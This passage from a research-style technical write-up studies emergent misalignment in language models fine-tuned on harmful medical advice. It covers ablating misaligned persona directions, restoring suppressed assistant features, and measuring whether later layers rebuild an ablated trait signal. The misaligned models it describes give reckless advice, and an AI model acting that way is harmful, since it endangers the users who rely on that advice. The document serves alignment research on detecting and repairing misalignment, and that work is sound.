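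All 36 questions were medical, so this experiment measured the behaviour the model had learned directly, not its spread to other subjects. Haseeb and Tahir measured broad misalignment after replacing five heads with the original model's versions, and found only partial repair.

### An ablation that produced more misalignment

Ablating a direction named after a bad trait can also make a model more misaligned. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues studied an "evil" persona vector and a related vector for social valence, roughly how good or bad a character is. Ablating these vectors raised misalignment rates above 40%, and amplifying them lowered the rates below 3%. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the evil vector simply caused evil answers.

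Aneja and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their abstract or say whether they ablated during fine-tuning or during generation. They report that vectors from an ordinary instruction-trained model can regulate misalignment in fine-tuned models, which suggests that they made at least some of the interventions after fine-tuning.

One possible explanation is that ablation sets the trait signal to zero whatever its sign. Suppose the average signal along the evil vector is −3 in a healthy model and −1 in its misaligned fine-tune, so both are on the good side of zero. Ablation raises the fine-tune's signal from −1 to 0, further from the healthy value. If amplifying means multiplying the existing signal, doubling it gives −2, which is closer to the healthy value. This would explain both observed effects.

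This explanation fails if amplifying means adding a positive amount of the evil vector, since that would push the signal towards the evil end. The vector would then need some protective function. For example, the model might use the vector to recognise and avoid harmful answers, and deleting it would remove that recognition. Aneja and colleagues call these directions "intrinsic guardrails", which fits a protective function, but the result alone does not show which explanation is right.

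Researchers can guard against the sign problem by measuring the average trait signal in both the healthy model and the organism before ablation. If the organism's average lies between zero and the healthy model's average, directional ablation, which sets the signal to zero, will move the organism's activation further from the healthy model's. A rise in misalignment is then not evidence of compensation, because the ablation itself could have caused it.

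### Suppressed assistant features

Fine-tuning on bad advice may also weaken something that normally keeps the model well behaved. Wang and colleagues had looked for features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) used the same method to examine the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most.

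Many of the features that best restored good behaviour related to answering questions or giving advice. The one whose activation had fallen furthest is most active on the token that opens every assistant reply, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Adding it back at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream, brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

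Many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when OpenAI subtracted them. Misaligned-persona features, however, could be used both to misalign the original model and to repair a misaligned one. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned features as driving misaligned behaviour and the assistant features as protecting against it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results in smaller open models. Strengthening a suppressed assistant feature in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 22.92% to 1.67%. Strengthening a feature for safety and consent warnings in a Qwen model cut the rate from 20.74% to 2.50%, and strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty in Gemma 2 had an even larger effect. Subtracting the features that most strongly induced misalignment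 was less reliable. It worked well in some models, but in Qwen and Gemma 2 it failed to restore good behaviour across training topics.

Ablating a misaligned direction does not restore a suppressed assistant feature unless the two overlap or one controls the other. A model could therefore stay partly misaligned even if ablation removes the trait signal completely and permanently, because the assistant feature that normally protects against misalignment is still weak. This could happen without any later component reacting to the ablation.

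These steering results do not prove that the suppressed assistant feature causes the misalignment that remains after an ablation, because adding a large vector can override a behaviour that arose for another reason. A more direct test would ablate the misaligned direction, restore the assistant feature only to its level in the healthy model, and check whether the remaining misalignment disappears. If it did, the suppressed feature would be a better explanation than compensation.

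Misaligned-trait directions may also be hard to separate from assistant directions. Nadaf's persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565 over the three layers he ablated. Deleting the subspace could therefore also remove some of the assistant signal and make the ablation look less effective than it was. Nadaf removed the overlap in his training-time experiment and got the same result, but he does not report doing this check on the finished model organism.

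### Explanations for the misalignment that remains

In Nadaf's experiment, about 64% of the organism's misalignment remained after the ablation. Compensation on that scale would be consistent with what McGrath and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found for single components, although their results can't be used to predict compensation for a trait. Nadaf measured the organism's answers, not how later layers responded to the ablation, so his experiment can't show whether compensation occurred.

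It is just as plausible that later layers write along the trait direction independently, because fine-tuning usually changes many layers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Nadaf's published organisms consist of the original model plus adapters, small trained matrices that modify the frozen weights. The adapters changed what attention and MLP blocks write in at least layers 12 to 35. Layers 31 to 35 come after the last ablation, so anything they learned to write along the trait direction would appear with or without the earlier signal.

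The experiment with 17 heads offers limited evidence against strong late writers in the model it tested. The researcher restored heads in earlier layers and left everything above layer 19 with whatever changes fine-tuning had made, and only one answer in 36 was unsafe. But the restored heads may have supplied enough good medical content to outweigh a late writer, so a small contribution from late layers could easily have gone unnoticed.

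The trait may also lie along several directions, and the researcher may have ablated only some of them. Wang and colleagues found several misaligned-persona features in GPT-4o, of which a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Ablating that feature alone could leave the others in place. Nadaf ablated up to four directions per layer, which reduces this risk, but four may not be enough. The same ablation removed all the misalignment from his simpler organism, in which one direction carried the whole trait. This result is consistent with the published organism having further directions. It is equally consistent with the published organism's later layers writing the trait independently, if the simpler organism's later layers had no misalignment training.

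A poorly estimated direction can leave a large remainder even if the trait has only one true direction and no later layer adds to it. Let u be the true direction and v the estimate, both of unit length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. If the trait contributes s·u to the activation, ablating v leaves

s·u − s·c·v,

whose component along u is s(1 − c²). An estimate with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction therefore leaves 36% of the signal. With a cosine of 0.6 it leaves 64%, the same share as the misalignment that survived in Nadaf's organism. The match is only illustrative, because misaligned answers need not fall in proportion to the signal.

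Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a cosine of 0.6 is still very high. An estimate with only that much overlap with the true direction could pass the usual checks. It would easily beat a random direction, and adding enough of it to a healthy model would produce misaligned answers. Nadaf's injection result therefore shows that his subspace contains something that causes misalignment, but not that it contains everything the organism uses. The direction in the 17-head experiment is even more doubtful because it was the difference between two whole models and so included any fine-tuning changes unrelated to unsafe advice.

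Finally, the researcher may have ablated at too few layers or token positions. Nadaf ablated at three layers. After the first ablation, components in layers 19 to 23 can write new trait signal, and other components in those layers can read it and convert it into something else before the second ablation at layer 24. Deleting the signal there does not undo the effect it has already had. Missed token positions are a less likely reason, since Nadaf describes the generation-time ablation as the counterpart of his training-time one, which covered every position.

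In the 17-head experiment, the researcher removed the direction at the single best layer in one run and at every layer in another. Removal at every layer would rule out most of these explanations, because no later component could leave a lasting signal along the removed direction, whether by compensating or by writing independently. The behaviour could still persist because it depends on other directions, because the direction was poorly estimated, or because compensation restores it by a route outside the removed direction. But the researcher did not report the number of safe answers separately for the two runs, so we can't tell from the 6 safe answers out of 15 which explanation is correct.

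Nadaf's random subspace helps explain the misalignment that disappeared but not the misalignment that stayed, because all five explanations are consistent with a random subspace having no effect.

To separate compensation from the others, a researcher would have to track the trait signal through the layers after an ablation and compare it with the signal in an intact run. The reported results of these experiments include no such measurement for a misaligned-trait direction, and a brief literature search found none elsewhere.

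Haseeb and Tahir come closest. They scanned all 36 layers of their organisms, but without ablating the direction. At each layer, they used activations at the last prompt token to compute how much closer the organism was than the original model to that layer's trait direction. In the medical organism, this gap shrank from 0.076 at layer 23 to 0.033 at layer 27. In the sports organism, it fell from about 0.073 at layer 23 to 0.066 at layer 27, then returned to 0.073 at layer 35. Because the gap can fall and rise again without ablation, a similar rise after ablation would not by itself show that later layers had compensated.

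## Measuring whether the trait signal returns

A researcher can test whether later layers compensate for an ablation by running the same text through the original model, the organism and the ablated organism, and recording the trait signal after every layer. The original model provides the normal level of the signal, and the intact organism shows what the later layers write without the ablation.

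### Three runs on the same text

The text has to be identical in all three runs because the trait signal depends on it as well as on the model's disposition. The question-and-answer pairs used for the log-probability margin are suitable. Haseeb and Tahir gave all three of their organisms answers generated by the medical one, and they warn that this could bias the comparison.

At each layer ℓ, the researcher computes the trait signal v·h at every token position and averages it over the positions of interest. If o, m and a are these averages for the original model, the organism and the ablated organism, the returned fraction is

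F_ℓ = (a_ℓ − o_ℓ) / (m_ℓ − o_ℓ).

It is 0 when the ablated organism has the same signal as the original model and 1 when it has the same signal as the intact organism.

Subtracting the original model's signal matters most when the fixed answers are misaligned. Even an aligned model may show some trait signal while it reads advice to stop taking a medicine, because it has to represent the recklessness of the text. Haseeb and Tahir avoided this problem by comparing their models at the last prompt token, before the answer begins, but that gives only one measurement per question.

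The returned fraction does not show why the signal is there. To find out why, the researcher takes the output of every attention head and MLP downstream of the ablation, computes its component along v, and compares this write in the intact and ablated organisms. McGrath and colleagues made the same comparison for whole layers, using the unembedding vector of the predicted token instead of a trait direction. Only a head or MLP whose write changes can be compensating. The intact run is needed here too, because later layers oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a form of correction that happens several times on nearly every token in ordinary forward passes.

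### A worked example

In this invented example, the original model's trait signal is zero at every layer. An early layer of the organism writes 10 units of signal, which the researcher deletes immediately afterwards. Three later components can write along v: an MLP that cancels 40% of the signal it receives, a backup head that writes nothing in the intact organism, and an independent writer that adds 2 units regardless of what came before.

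| Component | Write, intact | Write, ablated | Change | Signal so far, intact | Signal so far, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 10 | 0 (deleted) | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| MLP | −4 | 0 | +4 | 6 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 3 | +3 | 6 | 3 |
| Later writer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The ablation lowers the final signal from 8 to 5, so its total effect is a loss of 3. If the three later components had written the same values as in the intact model (−4, 0 and 2), the final signal would have been −2, so the direct effect is a loss of 10. The difference of 7 is compensation. Of this, 4 units come from the MLP, which no longer has anything to cancel, and 3 come from the backup head.

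The returned fraction at the end is 5/8, or 62.5%, but only 3 of the 5 units are new, and they come from the backup head. The other 2 come from the later writer, and the ablation never removed them. The fraction therefore doesn't show that later layers restored most of the trait. The MLP's 4 units of compensation are not part of the final 5, because the MLP writes nothing after the ablation. They only explain why the signal fell by less than 10.

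An organism with no compensation can have the same returned fraction. If an early layer writes 3 units and a later component that doesn't depend on it adds 5, the signal without ablation is 8. Deleting the early 3 leaves 5, so the returned fraction is again 5/8, even though no later component has changed what it writes.

The total amount of compensation follows from three recorded numbers. Let r be the signal the researcher removes, and let W and W′ be the sums of all later writes along v before and after the ablation. The final signal is r + W in the intact organism and W′ in the ablated one. Therefore

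compensation = W′ − W = r − (intact final signal − ablated final signal),

which gives 10 − (8 − 5) = 7 in the example. The comparison of individual writes then shows which components are responsible. Their changes must add up to the same total, which makes a useful check on the code. If they do not, the researcher may have missed a component or recorded its output in the wrong place.

Rounding can also distort the sum, because each change is a small difference between two much larger numbers. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studied merged models, made by adding the weight changes from two fine-tunes to one base model, and measured a small quantity found by subtracting activations across four runs. When Zhu recomputed each layer's contribution to that quantity in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision, it shrank to between 14% and 23% of its earlier value, so most of the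 original measurement had been rounding error. Comparing two runs is less sensitive to rounding than comparing four, but 32-bit precision is still worth using, as is checking that two identical runs agree exactly.

### Problems with the returned fraction

The fraction may not start at zero. If the original model has a signal of 1 throughout, directional ablation lowers the organism's signal to 0, below the original model's, and the fraction just after the deletion is (0 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about −0.11. With the other figures unchanged, it ends at (5 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 0.57. To make the fraction start at zero, a researcher can set the organism's signal to the original model's value at each position instead of deleting it.

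The fraction becomes unstable where the organism and the original model barely differ. For a similar ratio, Haseeb and Tahir report values only where the gap between the models is at least 0.001 in cosine similarity, and Nadaf reports a ratio only if the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero. It also helps to average before dividing. For example, if one prompt has a gap of 8 and a remaining signal of 4 after the ablation, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a remaining signal of 0.3, the two fractions are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Dividing the summed remaining signals by the summed gaps gives 4.3/8.1, or 0.53, which describes the data much better.

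A high fraction can be hard to interpret even when the measurement is sound. In a model merged from two fine-tunes, Zhu deleted the part of the activation that arises only from combining them. Later layers rebuilt this part to 99% of its normal size and in almost the same direction, unless the deletion was near the output. Zhu attributes the rebuilding to the separate effects of the two fine-tunes, which the deletion left in place. The result makes it more plausible that later layers could rebuild a trait signal from information in other directions. But the later layers in Zhu's model also amplify the combined part when nothing is deleted, so we can't tell from the 99% how much the deletion changed what those layers wrote.

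Later layers may also dampen any disturbance, whether or not it concerns the trait. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and measured, in the following layers, the stream's cosine similarity to an undisturbed run, its relative length, and its component along the added vector. It reports that the similarity returned towards 1 and the component decayed exponentially. If models respond to deletions in the same way, some of the signal will return after almost any ablation. A researcher can test for this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed signal and measuring how much of that disturbance later layers undo. If they undo as much of it as they do of the ablation, their response is not specific to the trait.

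### One fixed direction or a new one at each layer

The example uses the same direction v at every layer, so every component's write is measured along one vector and the sums are exact. But a model may represent the trait along one direction at layer 20 and another at layer 35. The signal along a fixed v would then fade in the intact organism even though the trait was still present.

Haseeb and Tahir instead estimated a separate direction at each layer. This follows the trait better, but the writes can no longer be summed across layers because they are measured along different directions. Signal that the ablation never removed can also look as if it has returned. If the directions at layers 20 and 21 have a cosine of 0.8, ablating the first leaves 36% of the signal along the second, as with a poorly estimated direction. A researcher who switches directions at layer 21 would therefore measure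 a returned fraction of 0.36 even if layer 21 had written nothing.

The worst option is to estimate a new direction from the ablated organism's own activations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows why, using an edit that shrinks some parts of an activation without deleting them. A linear readout fitted after the edit can undo the shrinking by changing its weights. For example, if the edit reduces a signal from 4 to 0.4, the new readout multiplies it by ten and appears to recover everything, even though the later layers have done nothing to restore it. The paper adds that such a readout is not, by itself, evidence about the text the model generates.

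There is a case for looking beyond directions fitted to the intact model, though. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from activations, points out that an intervention at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. An eraser fitted to the intact model may therefore miss some of the concept after erasure at an earlier layer, and a trait direction fitted the same way could miss some of the trait.

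A sensible compromise is to calculate the returned fraction twice, once with the ablated direction and once with the directions estimated at each layer of the intact organism. Each direction should stay the same across the three runs. The first calculation is for comparing writes, and the second checks whether the trait has moved to a different direction. If only the second shows a large remaining signal, the researcher should first rule out the imperfect overlap between directions described above as the cause.

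Each direction is also worth estimating separately on two halves of the data, to check whether the two estimates agree. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a direction behind a different unwanted behaviour. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.82 when computed as differences of averages, but 0.29 when computed with a regression method. If the directions are as unstable as the regression estimates, an apparent movement between layers could easily be estimation error.

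### Recovery in amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model's later layers recover a property deleted at an earlier one. They used BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them, and one of the properties they deleted was part of speech. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, then deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common class. After deleting the property at one layer, they let the model continue and trained a new probe at every later layer.

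When the words were visible, later layers recovered much of the information deleted in the first seven layers. The probes' accuracy was 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal after these early deletions, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points below after deletions in later layers. We would expect this if later layers rebuilt the property gradually, since a late deletion leaves fewer layers to do so.

When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, the pattern reversed, and early deletions did more lasting damage. After a deletion at the second layer, probes at later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class. They don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that a visible word's identity survives the deletion and largely determines its part of speech, so later layers can work out the part of speech again. For a hidden word, the model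 has to infer it from context.

Deleted properties can therefore become readable again in later layers, but this does not establish compensation. Elazar and colleagues did not compare what the later layers wrote with and without the deletion, and those layers may write part-of-speech information anyway. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can read, so a later layer could convert information that remained into a readable form. Part of speech is a much simpler property than a misaligned trait. New probes also have the same weakness as directions estimated from the ablated organism.

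### Which token positions to ablate

If the ablation covers only the answer tokens, the later writer in the worked example could be an attention head that copies 2 units from the prompt to the answer. It would write 2 with or without the ablation, and so count as an independent writer. If the ablation covered every position, the head would have nothing to copy and would write 0. A later component that still wrote 2 would be producing the signal from something other than the ablated direction.

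Both versions of the ablation are therefore worth running and comparing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used the wider version, deleting a refusal direction at every token position and every layer. A wide ablation also changes how the model processes the question, so misaligned answers could become less frequent partly because the model processes the question less accurately. If the answers become less coherent or relevant, the ablation has probably done more than remove the trait.

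Researchers can easily miss the special tokens that mark the start of a turn or the end of a sentence. Elazar and colleagues did not apply their deletion to BERT's special tokens because they had not trained the probes on them. In a chat model, the tokens that open the assistant's reply are especially important because every later answer token can attend to them.

A researcher also has to choose where to measure the signal. An average over the answer may hide that the signal returns completely at a few tokens and not at all at the rest, and Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly between tokens. The fixed text of a misaligned answer also contains reckless advice, which later answer tokens can attend to even if the ablation has removed the trait signal from every position. The later layers may then write new signal in response to that advice. The first few answer tokens have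 less of this text before them, so the researcher should report them separately.

### Signal and behaviour

The returned fraction describes the trait signal, but a developer mainly cares about the model's answers. The rate of answers judged misaligned isn't proportional to the signal, so the signal can change with little effect on the answers. When Nadaf added the persona subspace to a healthy model at five increasing strengths, the misaligned rates were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The rate more than doubled between the two highest strengths but rose by only 0.3 percentage points between the two lowest.

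An ablation could therefore remove most of the misaligned answers even if 62.5% of the signal remained. It could also remove half the signal without changing the answers much, if the model organism's signal started well above the level needed to produce misaligned answers. Neither result would be evidence of compensation. The log-probability margin is a better measure to compare with the signal because it uses the same fixed text, although it may not be proportional to the signal either.

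If misaligned answers continue while the trait signal stays at the original model's level through to the output, the remaining behaviour must depend on something other than v after the ablation. This could be a part of the trait that v never captured, or a response by later layers in other directions. Comparing writes along v cannot detect the latter. Ahmad and colleagues used a method that can, on a true/false task. They replaced a later component's activation with its value on a matching prompt that has the opposite answer, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They did this with and without the upstream intervention. The difference between the two decreases showed how much the component's contribution had changed, whichever directions it wrote in.

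The signal may also return without causing the behaviour. In Zhu's merged models, some combinations of fine-tunes made performance collapse. Deleting the combined part of the activation repaired none of the collapse, even when Zhu deleted it at every token position. To show that a returned trait signal affects the behaviour, a researcher has to delete it again and check that the margin or the misaligned rate falls further.

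### Return through the generated text

The measurements so far use fixed text, so the trait can't return through the organism's own answers. To detect that kind of return, the researcher repeats the ablation while the organism writes freely and compares the results with those on fixed text. Measuring the signal on fixed answers that begin innocently, as well as on misaligned ones, helps show how much of the signal comes from the wording.

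The best test of this kind uses steering, which adds a vector instead of removing one. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday topics while steering its activations towards an unrelated subject. When asked about probability, for example, the model began to write about body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. In 3.8% of responses, it restarted like this and improved on its first attempt, even though the steering continued throughout. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

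McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents (features from a sparse autoencoder) that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Ablating all 26, by setting them to zero, lowered the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of about 25%. Ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. The 26 latents therefore contribute to repeated attempts, but most of these attempts still occurred after the ablation.

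The restart seems to depend largely on the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of these corrections succeeded, compared with roughly half under steering. The off-topic text was enough to trigger these corrections, with no disturbance in the activations for the model to detect.

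McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself. They scored the relevance of its text under continued steering in 447 cases. Text written with no on-topic opening scored 8.7. Text that followed a supplied on-topic opening, as long as the model's corrected text, scored 30.4, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Earlier on-topic text therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points gained, or roughly half. They could not tell whether the rest came from internal resistance to the steering or whether the model's own correction was simply a more helpful context than the supplied opening.

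A researcher can adapt both controls to a trait ablation. In the first, the researcher takes an answer in which the trait reappears, cuts it off just before the first openly misaligned sentence, and gives the opening to the original model. If the original model also continues with misaligned advice, the text alone is enough to bring the behaviour back. In the second, the researcher keeps the ablation running and gives the organism either its own opening or an aligned one of the same length. If the misaligned rate is lower with the aligned opening, the difference measures how much the organism's own wording contributed.

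The steering results do not predict what those controls would find. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, and they contrast this visible recovery with the Hydra effect, in which the model compensates without saying so in its text. Their model was also returning to the question the user had asked. To recover its trait, an ablated model organism would have to move from a helpful answer back towards a harmful one, and nothing in its text would look like a mistake that needed correcting.

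## Varying the strength of the ablation

An ordinary ablation measures each later component twice, once with the upstream signal present and once with it removed. This can't show how the component behaves when the signal is only partly removed. The component may offset the signal in proportion to the signal's size, even without ablation, or it may do nothing until much of the signal is missing and then become active.

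Ahmad and colleagues argue that proportional offsetting explains self-repair. They say the components that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact model, as anti-erasure neurons do, and oppose it less when an ablation reduces it. Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant components that the ablation activates. A researcher has to weaken the signal by varying amounts to choose between these accounts.

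### Measuring an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B whether factual statements were true or false. They made each false statement by changing one detail of a true one. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the margin between the average logit of words for the right verdict and the average logit of words for the wrong one.

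They found one or two MLP neurons in each model that account for much of the verdict, and they call these neurons the core. Replacing the core's activations with those it has on the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin.

To weaken the core by degrees, they needed a scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement the model is reading and a′ its activation on the partner statement. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v is a dose of

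λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At a dose of +1, the neuron keeps its normal activation. At 0, it is set to the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1, it has its activation on the opposite statement. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then m is 3 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 4 on the true statement is a dose of +½, and setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5.

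### Measuring a later component at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues test what a later component contributes at a given dose by adding a second intervention while the first is in place. They run both the true and the false statement with the core at that dose. For the example neuron at +½, the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. They then copy the later component's activation from the false run into the true run and measure how far the margin falls.

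If the margin falls by 0.2, the component was contributing 0.2 to the right verdict, and if it rises, the component was opposing that verdict. Both margins come from runs with the same core dose, so the damage from the dose itself cancels out. The measurement is a total effect, so it also covers components that act through later ones.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution E changes with the dose along a straight line:

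E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is the component's contribution at dose 0, and γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight. For one Mistral neuron the fitted line is roughly −0.39 − 0.40λ, so the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.8 in the intact model, 0.4 at dose 0 and 0 at dose −1. A researcher who saw only the two end points might conclude that the neuron had reacted to the ablation, although its contribution follows the same line at every dose.

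A counterweight opposes the core's signal but can still support the verdict overall. For example, the fitted line for one direction in a Mistral attention head is 0.30 − 0.08λ. This direction adds 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and slightly more as the core weakens, so it would look like an ordinary contributor that an ablation had strengthened.

### How well the line fits

Before applying any dose, the researchers used the weights alone to choose candidate neurons and other small units whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Another seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

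They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained much of the variation at these new doses, from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama, and their predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range of a component's contribution.

This is good evidence that the responses are smooth but weaker evidence that they are linear, because the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves, though adding curvature barely changed the slopes.

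The slopes are also partly predictable from the weights. For each later component, the researchers measured how well the direction it reads from the residual stream aligns with the direction the core writes. Components with better alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment can't be used to distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates about equally well with a component's contribution in the intact model. It can therefore help narrow the search for counterweights but can't replace the intervention.

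The finding that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response rests on narrower evidence. It comes from one component in each of three models, excluding Mistral, and from experiments that swapped the core's activation for its partner's value. Deleting an activation often shortens the residual stream, but swapping it may not. Ahmad and colleagues say the result does not apply to deletions, so a researcher who zeroes a trait signal still needs to repeat the test with the normalisation scales fixed.

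They claim linearity only for doses between +1 and −1. Beyond −1, most responses flattened out, and only ten of the 68 components continued along the same line. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to the components they selected, and components whose output has no obvious connection with truth may behave differently. They also studied only one task, which has a one-word answer.

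### Testing the backup heads

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are the best-known candidates for components that become important only after another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup could be undetectable in the intact model. They construct two components with the same activation and the same gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. Once the main component is removed, one of them becomes important while the other still does nothing.

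The proof shows that perfectly dormant backups are possible, but it doesn't show that trained models contain them. The documented backup heads are only partly dormant, because they already contribute to the answer in the intact model. Their contribution also rose in steps as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, a pattern that a proportional response would also produce.

Ahmad and colleagues ablated two of the three name movers at varying strengths. Ten later heads in the published circuit could respond, and seven of them did so reliably and almost linearly, always with a negative slope. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five of the seven backup heads that could respond had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two hardly reacted.

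These slopes are not comparable to the rise of 1.11 logits that Gong and colleagues found across eight backup heads, though they look small beside it. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and added up the backups' direct contributions. Ahmad and colleagues ablated two name movers at varying strengths and measured total effects, which include any reaction by still later heads.

The response of one head, L11H10, followed a curve, falling and then rising as the dose changed. L11H10 receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7, which was also reacting. When the researchers dosed L10H7 along with the name movers, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in L11H10's response, up from 41%. A curved response can therefore come from an intermediate component, even if the component under study has no threshold.

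### A straight line or a threshold

Both accounts can be true of the same component, because a component that does nothing in the intact model may still respond in proportion to the missing signal. For example, a head that contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ at dose λ contributes nothing at a dose of +1, 0.5 at 0 and 1 at −1. This head is a counterweight with a slope of −0.5 by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but it also fits the description of a dormant backup.

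The accounts disagree only if dormancy involves a threshold. A head with a threshold might contribute nothing from +1 down to 0 and then rise to 1 at −1. A proportional head would match it at +1 and −1, but at +½ the proportional head contributes 0.25 and the threshold head still contributes nothing. The most useful measurements are therefore at small doses close to +1, where a proportional component has already started to respond.

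Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that the components they tested already show the response in the intact model. They accept that a component would be truly recruited if it had almost no slope in the intact model and became active only after an ablation, and they do not rule out that such components exist.

The fitted lines describe averages over hundreds of pairs, which could hide abrupt changes. If a component switched on abruptly but at a different ablation strength for each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly. A researcher should therefore plot single prompts as well as the average, though these plots will be noisier.

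### The doses of zero, mean and resample ablation

The dose formula shows that standard ablations differ widely in strength. Zero ablation is a dose of 2m/Δ, which is 0 only if the midpoint m is zero. The dose therefore depends on the component's usual activation, which the researcher does not control.

Mean ablation comes closer to dose 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. For a single pair, the dose can be far from 0 because the formula divides by the contrast, so a small contrast gives a large dose. For the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues dosed, mean ablation had a median dose of about 0, but the dose fell outside the range from +1 to −1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. In the true/false task, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1.

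The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. With a balanced set of true and false statements, about half the replacements come from the same kind of statement as the original and hardly change the component. The rest come from the opposite kind and nearly invert it. Averaging over the replacements therefore mixes doses near +1 with doses near −1.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the variation between random replacements to these uneven doses rather than to noise. This could explain some of the irregular self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found, since a component with a fixed slope responds by different amounts to different doses. But Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments with controlled doses, and the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used has no matched opposite prompt to define a dose.

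### Applying doses to a trait signal

For a trait direction, the organism and the original model can serve as the pair, though this extension is untested. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generated text. The closest they come to a trait is to suggest, without evidence, that counterweights already in the model may explain any partial recovery after a refusal direction is ablated.

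Suppose that at one token position the trait signal is 10 in the organism and 6 in the original model. The midpoint is 8 and the contrast is 6 − 10 = −4, so

λ(v) = 2(8 − v)/(−4).

A signal of 10 is a dose of +1, and a signal of 6 is a dose of −1. Directional ablation sets the signal to zero, which is a dose of 2 × 8/(−4) = −4. The models differ by 4 units, but the ablation removes 10, which leaves the signal far below the original model's value.

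To apply a smaller dose, the researcher sets the signal to a target t and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v, where t = m − λΔ/2.

In this formula, v is again the trait direction. Five doses from +1 to −1 give targets of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. At each dose, the researcher records what every later component writes along v on the same text.

The table shows three invented components. An MLP cancels 40% of the signal it receives. A backup head writes half a unit for each unit the signal falls below 8, and nothing otherwise. A later component adds 2 units regardless of the signal.

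| Dose | Signal set to | MLP | Backup head | Later writer | Final signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | −4.0 | 0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| +½ | 9 | −3.6 | 0 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 8 | −3.2 | 0 | 2 | 6.8 |
| −½ | 7 | −2.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.7 |
| −1 | 6 | −2.4 | 1.0 | 2 | 6.6 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2 | 6.0 |

The MLP and the backup head both rise by 4 units when the signal is zeroed, so a researcher who compared only that case with the intact organism could not tell their responses apart. Intermediate doses show the difference, because the MLP starts to change as soon as the signal is reduced, while the backup head changes only once the signal is below 8. The later writer does not respond at any dose.

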